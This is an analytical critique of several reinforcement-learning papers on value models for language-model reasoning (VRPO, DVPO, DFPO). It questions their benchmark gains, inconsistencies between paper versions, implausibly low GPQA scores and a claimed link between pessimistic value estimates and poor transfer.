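On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO lost nearly 16 points overall, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 71.6% to 50.4%, a drop far too large to be due to chance in the test. Zhu and colleagues blame GRPO's lack of a value model. In the conference version, however, they added Dr.GRPO, which also lacks a value model, and it averaged 39.60% on the same four tests. The collapse could therefore have come from GRPO's division by the standard deviation or by response length, which Dr.GRPO omits. VRPO's lead of 1.75 points over Dr.GRPO comes entirely from AIME24. On the other three tests, Dr.GRPO averaged 48.4% and VRPO 47.4%.

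Every method left Llama with a lower average accuracy than the starting model. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels, only 42.33% of which were right, and partly to the model's limited ability. VRPO had the smallest drop in average accuracy, but on MATH-500, the largest test, accuracy fell from 49.8% to 41.4% with VRPO, 42.4% with GRPO and 41.0% with PPO. VRPO's average was higher than GRPO's because it solved 10% of AIME24 and GRPO solved 3.33%, a difference of four attempts if the model tried each problem twice.

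The Llama model improved only when the researchers trained it on majority votes for the test questions themselves. VRPO then raised its accuracy from 25.31% to 26.14%, while GRPO lowered it slightly to 24.89%. Because the model had trained on these questions, the 0.8-point gain is weak evidence that it learned to reason.

The two versions of the VRPO paper also give different AIME24 scores for VRPO on Qwen3-8B, 33.33% in the first version and 46.67% in the conference version. The other three mathematics scores are unchanged. The text of the conference version still gives the old mathematics average of 60.55%, although the scores in its table average 63.88%. The new AIME24 score may be a correction or come from a new evaluation, but the paper doesn't explain it.

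In the conference version, VRPO averages 38.14% over all seven tests, ahead of REINFORCE++ at 36.60% and Dr.GRPO at 36.59%. With its earlier AIME24 score, VRPO would average 36.23% and rank third.

We can't learn about transfer from VRPO's seven-test averages either. For the Qwen3-8B baselines, its science scores are identical to those in the DVPO paper after science training, and its mathematics scores are identical to those after mathematics training. Each average therefore appears to combine scores from two separately trained models, each tested on the subject it was trained on. Zhu and colleagues write that they trained and evaluated each model on a single dataset.

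The shared figures also mean that the three papers aren't independent replications. They have many of the same authors, use the same pseudo-labelling procedure, and often compare a new method with the same earlier runs. An independent test would need another group to retrain the baselines.

### How much depends on thirty problems

After mathematics training, DVPO scored an average of 3.72 points higher than Robust Bellman PPO across seven tests. Most of that lead came from AIME24, where DVPO solved 56.67% of the problems and Robust Bellman PPO solved 36.67%. This 20-point gap accounts for 2.86 points, or 77%, of the average lead. On the other six tests, DVPO led by an average of only 1.0 point.

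To see how reliable the 20 points are, suppose that the model tried each problem twice, as the reported percentages suggest. DVPO then succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts and Robust Bellman PPO in 22. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.567 × 0.433/60 + 0.367 × 0.633/60) ≈ 0.089

or 8.9 points. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it in one comparison chosen in advance. But the researchers also chose DVPO's number of quantiles and tail size by comparing scores on these same tests, which tends to favour lucky results.

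The same calculation for all seven tests gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for the difference between two overall averages. AIME24 accounts for most of it. Here are the main gaps, with and without that test:

| Comparison | Gap, seven tests | Gap without AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| DVPO over Robust Bellman PPO, mathematics training | +3.72 | +1.00 |
| DVPO over Robust Bellman PPO, science training | +3.40 | +2.02 |
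| Robust Bellman PPO over PPO, mathematics training | +1.26 | +1.47 |
| Robust Bellman PPO over PPO, science training | −1.11 | −0.18 |
| Robust Bellman PPO over PPO, 1.7B model | −0.73 | −0.57 |

None of the three gaps between Robust Bellman PPO and PPO reaches one standard error. PPO's lead after science training nearly disappears when AIME24 is excluded. These results can't establish which method is better.

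The estimate of 1.6 points is rough. It overstates the error from sampling answers, because problems that the model always or never solves add no such error. But it omits the variation between training runs, which can produce different policies even with the same method.

Repeated training runs would measure both sources together, but the DVPO paper reports one run per method and setting. In the DFPO paper, Zhu and colleagues repeated only their own method. All four runs scored 55% or 56.67% on AIME24, a difference of one attempt in 60.

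The four DFPO runs vary surprisingly little on AIME24. Even if the model had an even chance on only ten of the thirty problems and always gave the same result on the rest, four runs would fall within one attempt of each other only about 4% of the time. The trained model may be very consistent on these problems, or the evaluations may have used the same random seed when sampling answers. Modest changes to DFPO's settings moved the AIME24 score much more, from 46.67% to 60%. Running the baselines with more seeds would help more than adding seeds for DFPO, because every reported gain also depends on the baseline's score.

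### GPQA scores below guessing

GPQA is normally a multiple-choice test with four options, so random guessing gives 25%. In these papers, Qwen3-8B scored 3.10% before training, and the best trained version scored 5.43%. A model that picked an option each time could hardly score so low, so the researchers must have scored GPQA another way, or the answer-checking program must have missed most correct answers.

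One likely explanation is that the options were removed and the model had to write out its answer. The first version of the VRPO paper prints a GPQA example without options, in which a nucleus splits into two fragments and the model must find the kinetic energy of the heavier one. The answer is 1 GeV, and a simple text comparison might well reject "1000 MeV" or a full sentence that contains the right value.

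The number of training questions also suggests that the answers were free-form. SuperGPQA offers up to ten options per question, and five random guesses among ten options contain a matching pair about 70% of the time. Only 38% of the questions met the requirement of two matching answers. Free-form answers would explain this lower rate because they can differ in wording. The evidence isn't conclusive, because another passage in the DVPO paper describes the threshold as more than two votes, and multiple-choice answers could fail that stricter test much more often.

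If the scores came from comparing text, part of any improvement could come from learning the expected phrasing. The changes are also tiny in absolute terms. Most of the reported GPQA percentages fit a test of about 550 questions, so PPO's 2.17% after science training would be 12 right answers and Robust Bellman PPO's 4.17% would be 23. Scores on SimpleQA and HLE are just as low, but this is less surprising because both tests ask very hard questions and don't always offer answer options.

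The science scores are therefore a poor measure of what a model has learned in science or transferred to it. After mathematics training, DVPO scored 4.04% on the three science tests and PPO scored 3.16%. Zhu and colleagues interpret such differences as better generalisation, which may be correct, but the output format would need checking first.

### The argument that pessimism harms transfer

In an appendix to the DVPO paper, Zhu and colleagues argue that Robust Bellman PPO gains stability and loses generalisation for the same reason. The argument has four steps:

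1. Taking the lowest of several value estimates makes the value model's training targets less noisy.
2. It also discards the information in the higher estimates.
3. Without that information, the policy doesn't learn about promising but uncertain ways of answering.
4. The loss does the most damage on subjects outside the training data.

The claim about noise is correct, but averaging reduces noise more than taking the minimum does. If three estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest has 0.56 times the variance of a single estimate. Their average has 0.33 times the variance, without any pessimism. The minimum is also sensitive to low outliers but not high ones. Estimates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.5, but 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.1.

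The method discards much more information if it takes the minimum over 200 predicted values than if it takes the minimum over a few value estimates. The lowest of three similar estimates is only slightly below their average. With 0/1 rewards, the lowest of 200 accurate quantiles is 0 unless the policy succeeds at least 99.5% of the time, so the value model would predict failure almost everywhere. The DVPO and DFPO papers differ on which minimum was used, yet they report the same scores for the method.

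The effect of lower values on the policy depends on λ. Suppose that two possible next tokens both lead to success 60% of the time. The three estimates after the familiar token are 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, and after the unusual one they are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The lowest estimates are 0.58 and 0.40. If the value before the choice is 0.49, the average advantages are:

| Next token | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
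| Familiar | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Unusual | −0.09 | +0.11 |

At λ = 0, training discourages the unusual token even though it is just as good as the other, which is the mechanism Zhu and colleagues have in mind. At λ = 1, both tokens get the same average advantage because the value is only a baseline. The training configuration listed for DVPO doesn't include λ, so it is unclear how strong this effect could have been.

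Training with Robust Bellman PPO led to long, incoherent answers outside the training domain, which also fits the argument badly. If pessimism lowers the value of all unfinished text by a similar amount, training with λ below 1 favours stopping early, as the example of value errors and response length showed. Uneven pessimism could still produce such answers, but Zhu and colleagues would need to show how.

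### What the transfer scores support

The last step of the argument is the one that the test scores address. If pessimism mainly harms transfer, Robust Bellman PPO should do relatively well in the trained subject and relatively badly in the other one. The average accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Model and training | Tests | PPO | Robust Bellman PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, mathematics | Mathematics (in-domain) | 58.40 | 60.56 | +2.16 |
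| 8B, mathematics | Science (out-of-domain) | 3.16 | 3.22 | +0.06 |
| 8B, science | Science (in-domain) | 2.76 | 3.56 | +0.80 |
| 8B, science | Mathematics (out-of-domain) | 63.27 | 60.74 | −2.53 |
| 1.7B, science | Science (in-domain) | 2.80 | 2.66 | −0.14 |
| 1.7B, science | Mathematics (out-of-domain) | 54.68 | 53.52 | −1.16 |

For the larger model, the results roughly match the argument's prediction. Robust Bellman PPO scores higher than PPO in both trained subjects and clearly lower in one of the two transfer tests. In the other transfer test, the two methods are nearly level, and using the slightly different PPO scores in the DFPO paper reverses their order. For the smaller model, Robust Bellman PPO scores lower on both subjects, which is weak support for the argument at best.

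Even in the clearest case, the model improved at mathematics after training with pessimism, though less than it did with PPO. Qwen3-8B averaged 58.40% on the mathematics tests before reinforcement learning. After science training, it had gained 2.34 points with Robust Bellman PPO and 4.87 with PPO. Zhu and colleagues' claim that the robust method severely degrades generalisation is therefore too strong for these tests.

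The difference of 2.53 points could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference between two four-test averages, calculated as before, is about 2.8 points. Two thirds of the difference comes from AIME24, where PPO succeeded in 31 of 60 attempts and Robust Bellman PPO in 27. Robust Bellman PPO scored slightly higher on MATH-500, the largest test, with 87.4% against 87.0%.

The added complexity of the value model may also have caused the deficit, regardless of pessimism. DVPO's ablation includes a version with quantile regression alone, which averages the three heads instead of taking the lowest. After the same science training, this version scored 61.37% on mathematics, 1.90 points below PPO, so three quarters of Robust Bellman PPO's deficit appeared without the pessimistic minimum. Because the results come from single runs, this only suggests that pessimism was not the main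 cause, but it is the closest thing to a control in the published results.

PPO's scores raise a more basic doubt about what "transfer" means here, because science questions seem unlikely to teach more mathematics than mathematics questions do. PPO averaged 63.27% on mathematics after training on science, but only 58.40% after training on mathematics, the same as before any training. In the DVPO paper, five of the six trained methods scored at least slightly higher on mathematics after science training than after mathematics training, or four of the six using the later figures for REINFORCE++ and Dr.GRPO.

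Science training may instead have changed how the model presents its answers. The researchers limited each round of generation to 4,096 tokens and scored the answer from the last round. A policy that learns to finish in time, or to put its answer where the checker reads it, can gain accuracy without new mathematical ability. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, rewarding the answer format alone had this effect on another Qwen model. PPO's gains after science training also came on tests where long solutions are common. Its score rose by 10 points on AIME24 and 9.2 on AMC23, but fell by 0.4 on MATH-500.

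The difference between the two sets of labels could also matter. Mathematics questions were kept only if three of five answers matched, so the model was already fairly consistent on them. If most responses to a question earn the same reward, the advantages are small and the policy learns little. Science questions needed only two matching answers, so their rewards probably varied more. This explanation and the one about format don't involve pessimism, but both could affect some methods more than others. For example, if Robust Bellman PPO learned the required format more slowly than PPO, it would appear to transfer less mathematical skill.

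Robust Bellman PPO may also be a weak implementation of the idea. Zhu and colleagues built it themselves as a baseline, and their paper reports no search over the number of heads or the degree of pessimism, although it compares several settings for DVPO. A milder version, such as the average of the heads minus a small multiple of their spread, might score better. AsyPPO's lower MATH-500 score with the minimum is some evidence that pessimism itself is unhelpful, but that comparison did not test transfer to another subject.

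A direct test would be to train one value model with several heads and change only how the update combines them, using the average, the minimum or something in between. Running each version at λ = 1 and at a lower value would show whether pessimism acts through the proposed mechanism. Several training seeds and a larger mathematics test than AIME24 would make a gap of two or three points meaningful. Recording how many responses finish within the limit and give a readable answer would also separate better mathematics from better formatting.
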